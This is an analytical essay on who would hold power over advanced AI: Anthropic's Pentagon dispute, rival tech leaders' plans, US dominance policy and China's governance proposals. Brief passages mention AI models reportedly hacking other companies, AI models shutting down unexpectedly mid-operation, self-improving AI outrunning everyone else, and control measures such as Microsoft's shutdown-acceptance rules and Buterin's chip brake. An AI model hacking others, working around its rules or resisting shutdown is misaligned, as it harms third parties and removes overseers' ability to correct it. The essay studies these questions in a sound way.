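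Amodei's doubts about nuclear deterrence make this problem worse. He thinks powerful AI might find and strike nuclear submarines, or attack the satellites that detect missile launches. A nuclear power that agreed would have a reason to act before it lost its deterrent. Amodei's answer is, in effect, to offer rivals generous terms so that they have less to fear from losing. But a rival would have to trust the coalition to keep offering those terms after winning.

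Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, however, likens talk of AGI setting off "desperate wars of control and resistance" to religious prophecy. If AGI is far away or unlikely to bring a sudden change in power, rivals have little reason to strike first, but democracies also have much less reason to form an entente.

The other difficulty is that a democracy may not remain one. The magazine Current Affairs objected that Amodei, after explaining the terrible power of AI, was working to hand it to "the world's most lethal military machine", under a president the writer considers an unhinged imperialist. The writer also found dividing countries into good democracies and bad autocracies "shockingly simplistic". Even if one doesn't share that view of the president, a durable advantage could outlast the institutions that made its holder trustworthy, and it would make them harder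 to restore.

Amodei accepts much of this. He compares armed democracies to an immune system, which people need but which can turn on them, and he proposes limits on surveillance, propaganda and weapons to prevent that. He would also require coalition members to reject AI-powered repression, but he has not explained who would enforce this against the United States. The other members would find it hard to expel the United States because they would depend heavily on American companies for their AI.

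### The dispute with the Pentagon

Amodei's limits faced a practical test within a month of the January essay. Anthropic was already a military supplier, and Amodei wrote in his *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that it had been the first frontier AI company to deploy models on the US government's classified networks. It had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using its model Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to the court opinion summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

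In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, told the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to accept. Amodei refused in a statement on 26 February. He said the department had threatened to remove Anthropic from its systems, to label it a "supply chain risk", and to invoke the Defense Production Act to force the company to remove the two safeguards. He called the last two threats contradictory, because the label implied that Anthropic was a danger, while using the act implied that Claude was essential.

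The government carried out the first two threats. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that on 27 February and 3 March, President Trump and Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk and ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products permanently. They also banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. Croxton notes in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* (2026) that the government normally gives this label to companies it suspects of ties to hostile states. Amodei wrote on 5 March, in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), that the formal letter was narrower and covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of the department's contracts, but Anthropic still went to court.

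The two sides disagree about what was at issue. Anthropic says that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic mass surveillance violates fundamental rights. Trump and Hegseth accused the company of endangering American lives with ideological posturing, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Hegseth also argued that its restrictions could compromise military operations. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, put the case more moderately in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026). Thayer wrote that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that a supplier of critical AI creates uncertainty commanders must take into account if it reserves control over lawful military uses.

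The Pentagon has a democratic argument on its side, since voters can remove a president but not the head of Anthropic. Amodei's remarks about public conversations are the best reply. If the law permits a kind of surveillance that legislators never imagined, then "any lawful use" includes something that no electorate has knowingly approved. That is a good reason for a company to refuse to help until legislators address it, but a weaker reason for the company to decide the matter permanently.

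Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two different laws, and the courts have split. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company in March and again on 27 August, when she found that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against it for its views on AI safety. She called the government's record "slim", struck down one designation, and blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. In Washington, a federal appeals court declined to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. In a passage quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, the judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in how the military obtained vital technology during a war.

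The same court upheld that designation on 25 September by two votes to one. The majority rejected the claim of retaliation and took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November.

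Anthropic's refusal is the best evidence so far that it is serious about its stated limits. It was a costly signal, an act that reveals intent because someone without that intent would not accept the losses it brings. Amodei knew of the threats when he refused, and the company says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. At an earlier event in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series*, the interviewer had asked him for examples to counter a cynic's view that Anthropic's mission was "all marketing". The refusal is a better example than most companies could offer. But its net cost is uncertain, because a reputation for principle attracts some customers and employees, and the estimate of billions comes from a party to a lawsuit.

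The limits Anthropic defended were also narrow. It was willing to help the military with nearly everything else, its surveillance clause protected Americans but not foreigners, and its objection to autonomous weapons would weaken as AI became more reliable. The first two points give foreign governments little assurance about how a victorious coalition would treat their citizens.

Above all, Anthropic gave up money to restrict what someone more powerful could do with its AI, whereas a company with a decisive advantage would have to give up power by restricting itself. The refusal also didn't prevent the government from seeking the same uses elsewhere. OpenAI soon signed its own deal with the department, and by September officials expected to finish moving all classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October, as Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads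 off Anthropic by October*.

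## Superintelligence for everyone or under central direction

Amodei would put a coalition of democracies in the lead and let it set the terms on which other countries benefit. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, thinks nobody should be in that position and would instead give every person a superintelligence and rely on people to restrain one another. Other technology leaders worry that nobody could stop a dangerous system once everyone had it. Nearly all of them promise that everyone will be able to use advanced AI, but they differ over who would hold the model weights, own the computers, and be able to change the system or switch it off.

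### Zuckerberg's quarrel with his rivals

On 30 July 2025 Zuckerberg published a short letter, Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*. He promised everyone an AI that knows its user deeply and helps them achieve their goals. He wrote that others in the industry wanted to direct superintelligence centrally towards automating all valuable work, after which "humanity will live on a dole of its output". His complaint is only about sharing the proceeds. People living on a dole depend on whoever pays it, even if they are comfortable.

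Zuckerberg named no one, and the description only loosely fits OpenAI, his best-known rival. OpenAI does define AGI in terms of economically valuable work. But Altman had already argued in *The Gentle Singularity*, in June 2025, that superintelligence should be cheap, easy to obtain and "not too concentrated with any person, company, or country". A year later OpenAI added that "entirely automating everything is not the future we want".

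The two men disagree mainly about alignment. Altman would solve it before spreading superintelligence widely, and he defines it as getting AI to pursue "what we collectively really want over the long-term". His example of failure is the social media feed, which exploits people's short-term preferences at the expense of their long-term ones.

Zuckerberg answered in August 2026 with a much longer essay, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. He thinks there is no collective answer because people have opposing values, so a single superintelligence would have to put some values above others and could not be benevolent to everyone. He would instead align each person's agent with that person's goals, within legal and safety limits. Altman wants to get the system right before sharing it, whereas Zuckerberg considers sharing it the main part of getting it right.

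He gives the example of a superintelligent lawyer. If only one person had one, that person could win in court with a bad case, but if everyone had one, justice would be fairer than today. Likewise, a single owner of superintelligent hacking tools could break into almost anything, but if everyone had them, defenders could repair every system. In an interview for Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), he said that centralization worried him more than any of the specific risks others were discussing.

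### Who would hold the weights and the off switch

In May 2025 Zuckerberg told Meta's shareholders that its assistant, Meta AI, had a billion monthly users. Those users have no right to decide how Meta runs it. If such an assistant became superintelligent, Meta could have a decisive advantage over its users even though they all had access to it.

Zuckerberg accepts part of this point. He writes that no one, including himself, should decide alone how superintelligence is deployed, and Meta is giving its independent directors the power to approve safety criteria and to check each release against them. But he acknowledges that Meta is "founder-controlled". He has a majority of shareholder votes, so he could replace directors who refused him.

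Altman's essay is vaguer. He wants users to have a lot of freedom "within broad bounds society has to decide on", but he doesn't explain how society would decide on them or make OpenAI comply. OpenAI released the weights of two smaller models in August 2025, but not those of its best models.

Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, would place more limits on the AI system than on its owner. *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025) describes a "subordinate, controllable AI" with restricted autonomy, usually built for a single field. An early example is a diagnostic system that solved 85 percent of a medical journal's hardest cases, compared with about 20 percent for the best doctors. *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that Microsoft would give up some capability to keep that control.

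In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its AI models and invited public comment in *Humanist AI in practice* (Microsoft AI, 2026). Suleyman called it a constitution of sorts in an interview with Reuters (*Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*, 2026). *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, 2026) reports that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept shutdown, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft has not yet trained models on the draft, but it is meant to guide development from 2027 (Revell, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, 2026). The rules require human control without settling which people would have it, and Microsoft would keep the weights.

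Elon Musk has taken both sides. When he and Altman launched OpenAI in December 2015, he told the journalist Steven Levy that the best defence against misuse was to give AI to as many people as possible. In 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems, then announced his own AI company, xAI. He hoped that an AI built to understand the universe would spare humanity because people are an interesting part of it. That makes safety depend on one system's good character, an approach Zuckerberg rejects. In August 2025 xAI released the weights of Grok 2.5, a month after launching the far better Grok 4. That October, Musk told Tesla investors that he would not feel comfortable building a "robot army" without a strong influence over it.

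In early 2025 Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, proposed an international centre he called a "CERN for AGI", after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that European states fund and govern together. He would add an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency and a body like the United Nations through which many countries would decide how to use the systems. This would give outsiders more decision rights than any other plan here, but Hassabis has not worked out who would keep the weights. CERN is no guide on this point, because its founding convention requires it to make its results generally available, and a project meant to contain a dangerous system could not do that. For now, Google trains its Gemini models itself and keeps their weights.

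Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, distrusts every centre of power, including public ones. Unchained quotes him objecting to plans for "giving a small group of people extreme and opaque power" and hoping they use it wisely. His alternative is d/acc, which *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence* (Buterin, 2025) summarises as "decentralized, democratic, and differentiated defensive acceleration". Society would speed up technologies that help people protect themselves. *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration* (Wiblin and Harris, 2024) lists physical resilience, such as satellite internet that survives a disaster, and protection against disease, such as faster vaccine development.

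But Buterin thinks that accelerating the good things is not enough, according to Bitcoinist, and wants liability rules for AI. If those proved too weak, he would consider making industrial AI chips stop working unless several international bodies all signed a permit each week. A single permit would cover all such chips worldwide, so the bodies could not stop one country's chips and leave another's running.

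| Leader | Who would hold the weights | Who would own the computers | Who could change or stop the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zuckerberg | Meta, and anyone for the models it opens | Mostly Meta and other large firms | Meta, with board review of releases; nobody could recall downloaded copies |
| Altman | OpenAI, for its best models | OpenAI and its suppliers | OpenAI, within bounds that society would set |
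| Suleyman | Microsoft | Microsoft | Microsoft and the people it authorises |
| Musk | His companies, which open some older models | His companies | Musk, to judge by his remarks on robots |
| Hassabis | Not settled; presumably the joint project | Presumably the member states | An international body, with inspectors |
| Buterin | Many independent holders | Many independent owners | Each holder; international bodies acting together could pause all industrial chips |

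Most of these plans would leave a company in control. Even Zuckerberg, who argues hardest against centralization, would have Meta train the leading models and run them for billions of people. Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future agrees with him about open-source AI, but says that only Meta will benefit if everyone uses AI that Meta designed, even if it is fully open (Chan and Ortutay, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*).

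### Whether many AIs would keep one another in check

Advocates of distribution make three arguments, and each requires a different kind of sharing. The first is that many people trying things will discover more than a central planner. Zuckerberg's examples are the Wright brothers, who worked in a bicycle shop, and Michael Faraday, a bookbinder's apprentice who worked out how to generate electricity. No committee would have picked them in advance. But this argument only requires that inventors have access to a powerful AI, which a central owner could also provide.

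Another argument is that a single system is a single point of failure. Altman states it best when he warns that "a small misalignment multiplied by hundreds of millions of people" can do great harm. Giving everyone an agent does not remove this danger if the agents all run on the same model, because they will share its flaws. Zuckerberg partly answers this by calling for several leading laboratories whose models have different values, but his own plan for billions of people to use Meta's agents would not provide that variety.

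The most important argument concerns power. Zuckerberg writes that hoping for a benevolent absolute ruler has not led to good outcomes historically, and he is surely right. A central controller can make mistakes or turn on the people it serves, and if it had a decisive advantage, nobody could correct it. However, people can check a company only if they have something it can't take away, such as model weights, their own computers or enforceable decision rights. Access alone is not enough, and it would also be unequal, since Meta plans to offer free versions and auction additional computing power. A litigant who could afford a thousand times as much computing as the other side would still get better legal help.

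Those who want someone in charge worry first about misuse. If n people each have an independent probability p of using superintelligence to cause a catastrophe in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With a billion users and a one-in-a-billion chance for each, that comes to about 63 percent. A single owner would have to be very untrustworthy to be as dangerous. But the formula leaves out defenders, and Zuckerberg relies on them, expecting police, armies and companies to have more computing power than criminals, and sometimes better models. There is some evidence for this in software. After a security incident, the AI platform Hugging Face used widely available open models to patch vulnerabilities.

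Zuckerberg's case is harder to make for biology than for lawsuits, which have two sides and a judge, because the victims of an engineered virus may not know they are under attack until they fall ill. He admits there is little precedent. He would control dangerous materials, speed up the approval of new treatments, and change strategy "if we begin to see harmful examples emerge". By then, Meta could not take back any weights it had released. He also promises a private mode that even Meta cannot see into, which would protect dissidents from the state but also prevent Meta from seeing when someone was using it to plan a poisoning.

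The next worry is a race. Suleyman describes a collective action problem, in which less safe versions of superintelligence may develop faster and operate more freely than careful ones. Zuckerberg's essay contains a striking admission on this subject. Once AI can improve itself, he writes, any laboratory that doesn't devote substantial computing power to self-improvement will fall behind. A self-improving system might get 100 times as much intelligence out of the same hardware, and so outweigh everyone else combined. Suppose it has a share s of the world's computing power and uses it m times as efficiently as everyone else. It outweighs the rest if

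s × m > 1 − s, or s > 1 / (1 + m)

When m is 100, just under 1 percent of the world's computing power is enough. Zuckerberg's remedy is for companies to commit the "significant majority" of their computing power to people's own goals. By his own figures, even 98 percent would be too little unless the people using it also received the improvements. A company would presumably share them with its customers, but it would have little reason to share them with its rivals. He also suggests that several laboratories might reach self-improvement at about the same time, but that would depend on luck. So distribution as Zuckerberg describes it could still end in a decisive advantage.

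Finally, somebody may need to stop a system that has become dangerous. In December 2025 Suleyman pledged that Microsoft would stop development if AI began to threaten humanity, according to Open Magazine's *Inside the Rise of Mustafa Suleyman, the Man Steering Microsoft’s AI Conscience*. His pledge covers only Microsoft, and he writes that containment is a job for "every commercial lab, every start up, every government". Zuckerberg says laboratories should "coordinate and adjust appropriately" if a self-improving AI shows signs of harmful behaviour, but he does not propose a body that could require them to. He also warns that delaying American models by even a month could let foreign ones get ahead. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a pause, asked why Meta thought anyone could control something "exponentially smarter", given that AI models, including Meta's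 own, had recently hacked other companies.

Buterin's brake is the best attempt to satisfy both sides, because it separates the power to stop AI from the power to use it. The bodies that controlled the brake could halt everyone's AI without gaining a lead themselves. However, it would leave a gap because Buterin would exempt consumer hardware, and Meta now has an open-weight model that runs on two desktop computers.

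### Meta's record on open weights

Meta had been the leading American advocate of open weights since it introduced its Llama models in 2023, but in the July 2025 letter Zuckerberg wrote that it would need to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*, took this as a sign that Meta might be preparing to scale back. Griffin and Wagner (2026), in *Five Takeaways From Zuckerberg's 6,500-Word Manifesto on AI*, describe a pivot away from open source over the following year. Zuckerberg implicitly acknowledged that Meta had stopped releasing open source models when he promised in August 2026 to "resume releasing some open source models soon".

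On the same day, he pledged to open Muse Spark 1.2, then Meta's latest model, along with a family of small models for laptops (Sunil, 2026, *Meta to release new AI model's weights*). On 15 October the company released the weights of Muse Spark Open with an announcement, *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (Meta, 2026). The model has 816 billion weights and fits on two Mac Studio computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each. Chen (2026) called the release a reversal in *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*, but the licence has "limited commercial terms" that let many but not all developers use the model for free.

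Meta launched Muse Spark 1.3 in September. The company would not say whether it would open the model's weights, according to *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Meta wants to keep a more advanced system, Muse Wonder, proprietary.

All of this is consistent with the 2025 letter, in which Meta promised to be careful and reserved the choice for itself. It is also consistent with Zuckerberg's 2026 warning that the most dangerous course is for laboratories to train powerful models and keep "them for themselves", provided that selling access doesn't count as keeping them. But it is a weak form of the balance of power he describes, because Meta has newer weights than the public.

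The October release still transferred real power, because anyone with the hardware can run the model for as long as they like, whatever Meta later decides. It is weaker evidence of Zuckerberg's convictions, because openness also suits a company that is behind. Sunil quotes Neil Shah of the research firm Counterpoint, who sees "insatiable demand" for non-Chinese open models and thinks Meta can meet it. A company well ahead of its rivals would give up much more by publishing its best weights, and Meta has not yet been in that position.

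## The United States and the aim of AI dominance

Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic are all American companies, so the US government could overrule much of what their leaders have promised. The United States also had about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputer performance in mid-2025, according to *Trump’s AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025), a comment from the London think tank Chatham House. Presidents Biden and Trump both declared that the country must lead in AI. Biden wrote that the lead should serve the world as well as the United States, while Trump has mostly described it as a benefit to Americans and a basis for exports.

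### From leadership to dominance

In the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (24 October 2024), Biden called for the United States to lead the world in developing safe AI, use powerful AI for national security, and help build international rules that would promote "worldwide benefits from AI". To succeed, the country would need to lead in "developing effective global norms" and take part in institutions rooted in international law and human rights, as well as have the best technology.

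Biden argued that foreigners would gain from the American lead even if they had no direct share in it. He said it would help like-minded countries and organisations reduce the risks of misuse and accidents, and would hold back "digital authoritarianism". Losing the lead, he warned, would erode human rights and democratic norms worldwide. His concrete offers were much smaller, such as a pilot programme to give computing power and data to researchers who lacked them, including "trusted international collaborators". He also told agencies to speed up visas for foreign AI experts and to protect American techniques from foreign spies. Other countries would thus benefit mainly from American leadership and the rules it promoted, and much less from anything the United States gave them.

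Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day back in office, and on 23 January 2025 he signed Executive Order 14179. It committed the country to sustaining and enhancing its dominance in AI to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. Officials listed the same three purposes that July in their summary of *America's AI Action Plan*, and added that all three were "for the American people".

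At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told other leaders that the United States meant to stay ahead in AI, keep American AI the gold standard worldwide and be the partner of choice for other countries. He warned them against relying on technology from authoritarian governments. He also attacked regulation, saying that onerous rules would "unfairly benefit incumbents" and paralyse one of the most promising technologies in generations. The administration later quoted this passage in the Action Plan, and CNAS reproduces it. Vance wanted partners to write fewer rules and use American AI, whereas Biden had invited them to write rules with the United States.

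### An alliance built on exports

The administration published *America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025. It opens with a quotation from Trump, who calls it a national security imperative to "achieve and maintain unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The administration compares the AI race to the space race. That is an odd precedent for domination, because the Soviet Union kept its missiles and continued to fly its own cosmonauts after Americans reached the Moon first.

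The administration expects the lead in AI to bring the United States "an industrial revolution, an information revolution, and a renaissance" all at once. It predicts new drugs and materials, well-paid jobs building datacentres, and a higher standard of living for all Americans. It also says AI will complement workers rather than replace them, though its plan does not include a share of the companies' profits for them.

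The administration aims to spread American AI systems, hardware and standards abroad to "leverage this advantage into an enduring global alliance", while preventing adversaries from "free-riding" on American innovation. It would export AI to allies and partners, counter Chinese influence in international bodies, and close gaps in the controls on chips and chip-making equipment. Janet Egan of CNAS called this a markedly different approach from Biden's, which had ended in the AI Diffusion Rule, an attempt to regulate access to advanced chips around the world. Trump had rescinded that rule and announced large AI deals with Gulf states.

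On the day he launched the plan, Trump signed an order to promote AI exports. The order has the broadest statement of purpose of any of these texts. According to the extract in George Mason University's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack, Executive Order 14320* (2025), the United States must ensure that "American AI technologies, standards, and governance models are adopted worldwide", which would strengthen relationships with allies and "secure our continued technological dominance". A country that adopted the governance models would be taking its rules for AI from the United States as well as its chips.

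The order told the Commerce Department to invite groups of companies to propose "full-stack" packages, which combine everything a country needs to run AI, from chips and datacentres to models, security and finished applications. The companies must name the countries they want to sell to, explain who would build, own and operate the datacentres, and list the federal help they want. The government can then support the packages it chooses, for example with loans and guarantees. The order does not require the buyer to own any part of the package, so a country might end up with its own datacentre or with a subscription to somebody else's.

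The plan makes a firmer offer through open-weight models, which a foreign government can download and keep using even if relations with Washington worsen. The administration wanted American developers to release such models because they could become global standards and so have "geostrategic value". Chinese companies led in open-weight models at the time. But the administration left the decision to release a model "fundamentally up to the developer", so it was promising favourable conditions for open models without guaranteeing that any would be released.

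### Science, security and a new name

On 24 November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which gives the government a direct part in building AI for research. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* (2025), the Energy Department is to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data into a "closed-loop" platform. In such a system, AI can plan an experiment and use the result to choose the next one. The stated purpose is faster scientific discovery, but Trump's order, as quoted in Ballotpedia's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), begins by placing the mission within a "race for global technology dominance". A treatment discovered this way could help patients anywhere, depending on patents, prices and publication.

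An order the following month, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), says in its first sentence that AI leadership will promote American security "and dominance across many domains". This presents the lead in AI as a means to superiority elsewhere, which is closer to the idea of a decisive advantage, although the order does not name those domains.

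By June 2026 the administration was also worried about what the strongest models could do to American computer systems. In the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an order of 2 June, Trump promised an "America First cybersecurity effort" that would improve both national security and "our global AI dominance". Developers may voluntarily give the government access to a model with dangerous cyber abilities up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities are among those who should get help with their defences, in some cases from the models themselves. The order mentions adversaries as thieves of American technology but does not mention allies. This omission is weak evidence of indifference to allies, because the order mainly concerns domestic networks. But foreign hospitals run much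 of the same software, and attackers who can't get into American hospitals might target them instead.

On 29 September Trump ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, reports that Trump thought "artificial" made the technology sound fake, and that he had put two alternatives to a vote on social media. The order applies the new name to everything US law already defines as AI, including ordinary software, and gives Trump's science adviser 60 days to propose a new definition to Congress. An official vow to lead the world in Super Intelligence is therefore not necessarily a vow to build AI that far exceeds human ability.

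On the same day, the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House. On 4 October Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. In a post quoted in ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026), he wrote that its job is to ensure that America continues to lead the world and to "improve the lives, of all Americans". The group has 120 days to work out a policy. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that some of the officials involved have encouraged a degree of government oversight, while others fear that it would slow development or reduce competition. Scott Kupor, a co-chair, said there was "no daylight between the president and anyone else" on the need to win. The two camps disagree about how much regulation is compatible with winning, and neither has said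 what the country should do with a victory.

### What other countries would receive

These texts offer the most to allies, who may buy American AI with the US government's help. The Action Plan says it is imperative that the United States "and its allies" win the race. Its offer extends to any country willing to join the American alliance, and the deals with Gulf monarchies suggest that a country need not be a democracy. The offer is open to more countries than Amodei's entente, but it commits the United States to less, because the United States would not have to defend its customers or agree on safety rules with them.

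The United States intends to give its rivals, in practice China, as little as possible. The administration has not published anything like the bargain that Amodei would offer a defeated rival. However, IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap* (2026) summarises a report that the two countries agreed during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026 to set up a dialogue on superintelligence and a channel for AI-related incidents. Such a channel could stop an accident from becoming a war. Chinese leaders also have reason to want to know how the United States would treat them if it won, and they would not learn that from the channel.

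The Action Plan presents the rest of the world mainly as a market that will go to either the United States or China. Federal loans might help a poor country buy a package, but the plan contains nothing like Biden's aim of worldwide benefits or Amodei's hope of rapid growth in the developing world. It promises no share of the proceeds to anyone outside the United States, although foreign buyers could make money by using what they bought.

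None of the texts explains when the race would be over. Trump wants to "maintain" dominance as well as achieve it, which suggests that neither the race nor the restrictions on rivals would have a natural end. He has not said whether the United States would accept any limits on using a decisive advantage against other countries. Biden came closer by tying American success to international law, but he did not discuss what would happen if the law and the advantage conflicted.

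### The argument for an American lead

The administration argues that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards. If that is right, American restraint would leave the lead to China, where the Communist Party controls the courts and the press and can require companies to censor their models. The Action Plan therefore tells officials to test Chinese models for party talking points. The United States has elections, independent judges and private companies that can defy the government in public. These safeguards also benefit foreigners, because they make abuses easier to discover and reverse. Biden had a very different view of regulation but made much the same argument when he warned that losing the lead would weaken democratic norms worldwide.

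The second part of the case is that exports spread the benefits faster than any plan for sharing them. Most countries cannot build advanced AI on their own. Chatham House cites an estimate that the European Union's planned "gigafactories", together with France's more ambitious projects, would supply perhaps 2 percent of the world's computing power once they were running in 2027. If even Europe is so far behind, a smaller country that insists on its own AI may wait many years for tools its doctors and teachers could use now. A government that buys an American package gets those tools without negotiating a treaty. Exports also give the United States a self-interested reason to treat other countries well, because a seller with competitors has to keep its customers reasonably happy.

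This argument is probably right about the next few years but less convincing about a decisive advantage. Elections and courts make a government answer to its own citizens, and foreigners cannot vote in American elections. Even as an open society, the United States has done things to other countries that it would not have tolerated at home. Allies could make up for this if they had some way to restrain the United States, so much depends on what kind of alliance the administration has in mind.

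### Customers or partners

Within a week of the plan's release, Chatham House argued that it contains penalties for China but no incentives for allies, and that it treats the rest of the world as a market that either the United States or China will supply "top to toe". Chatham House said full-stack packages would tie countries into "dependent tech ecosystems", much as Microsoft Office did with office software. If the United States came to dominate AI, in this view, it would do so through its enormous market power rather than by leading international institutions.

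The plan's terms on who makes decisions mostly support this reading. The administration wants allies to build on American technology and adopt American standards, but offers them no vote on either. It criticises the United Nations, the OECD and the G7, where allies do have a voice, for promoting burdensome regulation. It would also encourage allies to copy American export controls and not to supply rivals with anything American firms are barred from supplying, and it suggests tariffs and other penalties for those who refuse. Sellers do not normally restrict whom their customers trade with, so in this respect allies would have the obligations of partners but no say in setting them.

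Chatham House partly qualifies its own criticism on access. It saw the plan's support for open-weight models as an opportunity for countries such as Britain to build their own industries on American foundations. A country that did this would be a less dependent customer, though it would still need chips to run the models. The plan also allows for cooperation on security but, as Chatham House notes, does not call for global collaboration on AI safety.

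The order does not specify ownership, and this also affects how independent a buyer would be. A buyer that owned its datacentres and ran open-weight models in them would have considerable independence, while one that rented a closed model running in an American company's datacentres could lose access to both at once. Both arrangements would count as exports and towards the spread of American AI, so the administration could meet its goal without making anyone more independent. When the plan came out, Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS saw a tension between publicly calling for dominance and asking allies to build on American technology, because foreign governments already feared that Washington would use digital dependence as it had used trade. He thought partnerships that protected these governments' sovereignty would work better than expecting "outright dependence".

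Buying AI from American companies can have advantages for other countries. Customers can compare prices, complain and switch suppliers, and many countries would rather pay for AI than accept it as a favour with political conditions. But they can switch only while someone else sells something comparable. At present that is largely China, whose open-weight models give American companies a reason to offer good terms. If the United States achieved the unchallenged dominance that Trump calls for, its customers would lose that alternative, and the plan includes nothing to replace it.

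## China's call for equal rights to develop AI

For most countries, the main alternative to American AI is Chinese AI. The Chinese government's proposals to the rest of the world start from the principle that every country should have an equal right to develop AI. They do not discuss what China would do with a decisive advantage. Since 2023, the government has added an action plan, some offers of help and an international organisation based in Shanghai.

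### What the right covers

Xi Jinping, China's president, proposed the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) says all countries should have "equal rights to develop and use AI", whatever their size, strength or social system.

As part of this call, China opposes "forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries from developing AI" and disrupting the supply chain through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". These objections are obviously aimed at the American export controls that keep advanced chips out of China. They would also apply to the entente Amodei described a year later, because it would deny chips to adversaries.

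China also wants countries to share knowledge about AI, release the technology "under open-source terms", and assist developing countries, which it says should have a greater voice in how AI is governed. It supports discussing an international institution within the United Nations to govern AI. If other countries accepted its call for equal rights, China would gain access to better chips without giving anything up. Sharing its technology and assisting developing countries would require concessions from China, so these proposals are a better test of its sincerity.

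The Chinese principle differs most sharply from Amodei's offer in applying regardless of "social system". His offer has political conditions, whereas the Chinese principle gives a dictatorship the same right as a democracy without requiring it to change. But the right belongs to states, so it doesn't help a citizen whose government blocks an AI system. China also wants suppliers to obey the laws of the countries they serve, which would rule out Amodei's idea of providing AI to people in hostile countries without their governments' consent.

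Even if all countries have an equal right to develop AI, one could still pull far ahead of the others. The passage on monopolies condemns using them to create barriers, but not having one. A country could therefore gain a decisive advantage without violating the principle, as long as it didn't obstruct others along the way. It would violate the principle if it then used its lead to stop others from catching up, which is how Bostrom's singleton would keep its position. Following the principle would substantially limit what a winner could do.

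The initiative is much weaker on military power. China asks all countries, "especially major countries", to be prudent and responsible in developing military AI, but proposes no specific limit.

### From a principle to an organisation

In July 2025 the ministry published its 13-point *Global AI Governance Action Plan* at the annual World AI Conference in Shanghai. China called for more datacentres, networks and clean power, and for helping the Global South, roughly the world's developing countries, to "truly" use AI. It encouraged the leading AI countries to build infrastructure and laboratories jointly with poorer ones. The United Nations was to be the main channel for this work.

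The plan also narrowed the idea of open source. China called for the open flow of "non-sensitive technology resources", and its examples of what to share were technical documents and instructions for connecting software to an AI system. Neither would let a country run the system itself. The plan does not define "sensitive", but a model good enough to give its owner a decisive advantage would surely count.

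In September 2025 China proposed five campaigns in the ministry's *AI+ International Cooperation Initiative* (2025). They would spread the use of AI in public well-being, science, industry, culture and training. For example, telemedicine could reach remote regions, and AI could help restore damaged cultural treasures. China spoke of "AI-enabled dividends" but mentioned no sums of money, and it asked every country to run the campaigns itself. The dividends would be whatever each country earned by using AI, with no claim on the profits of Chinese companies.

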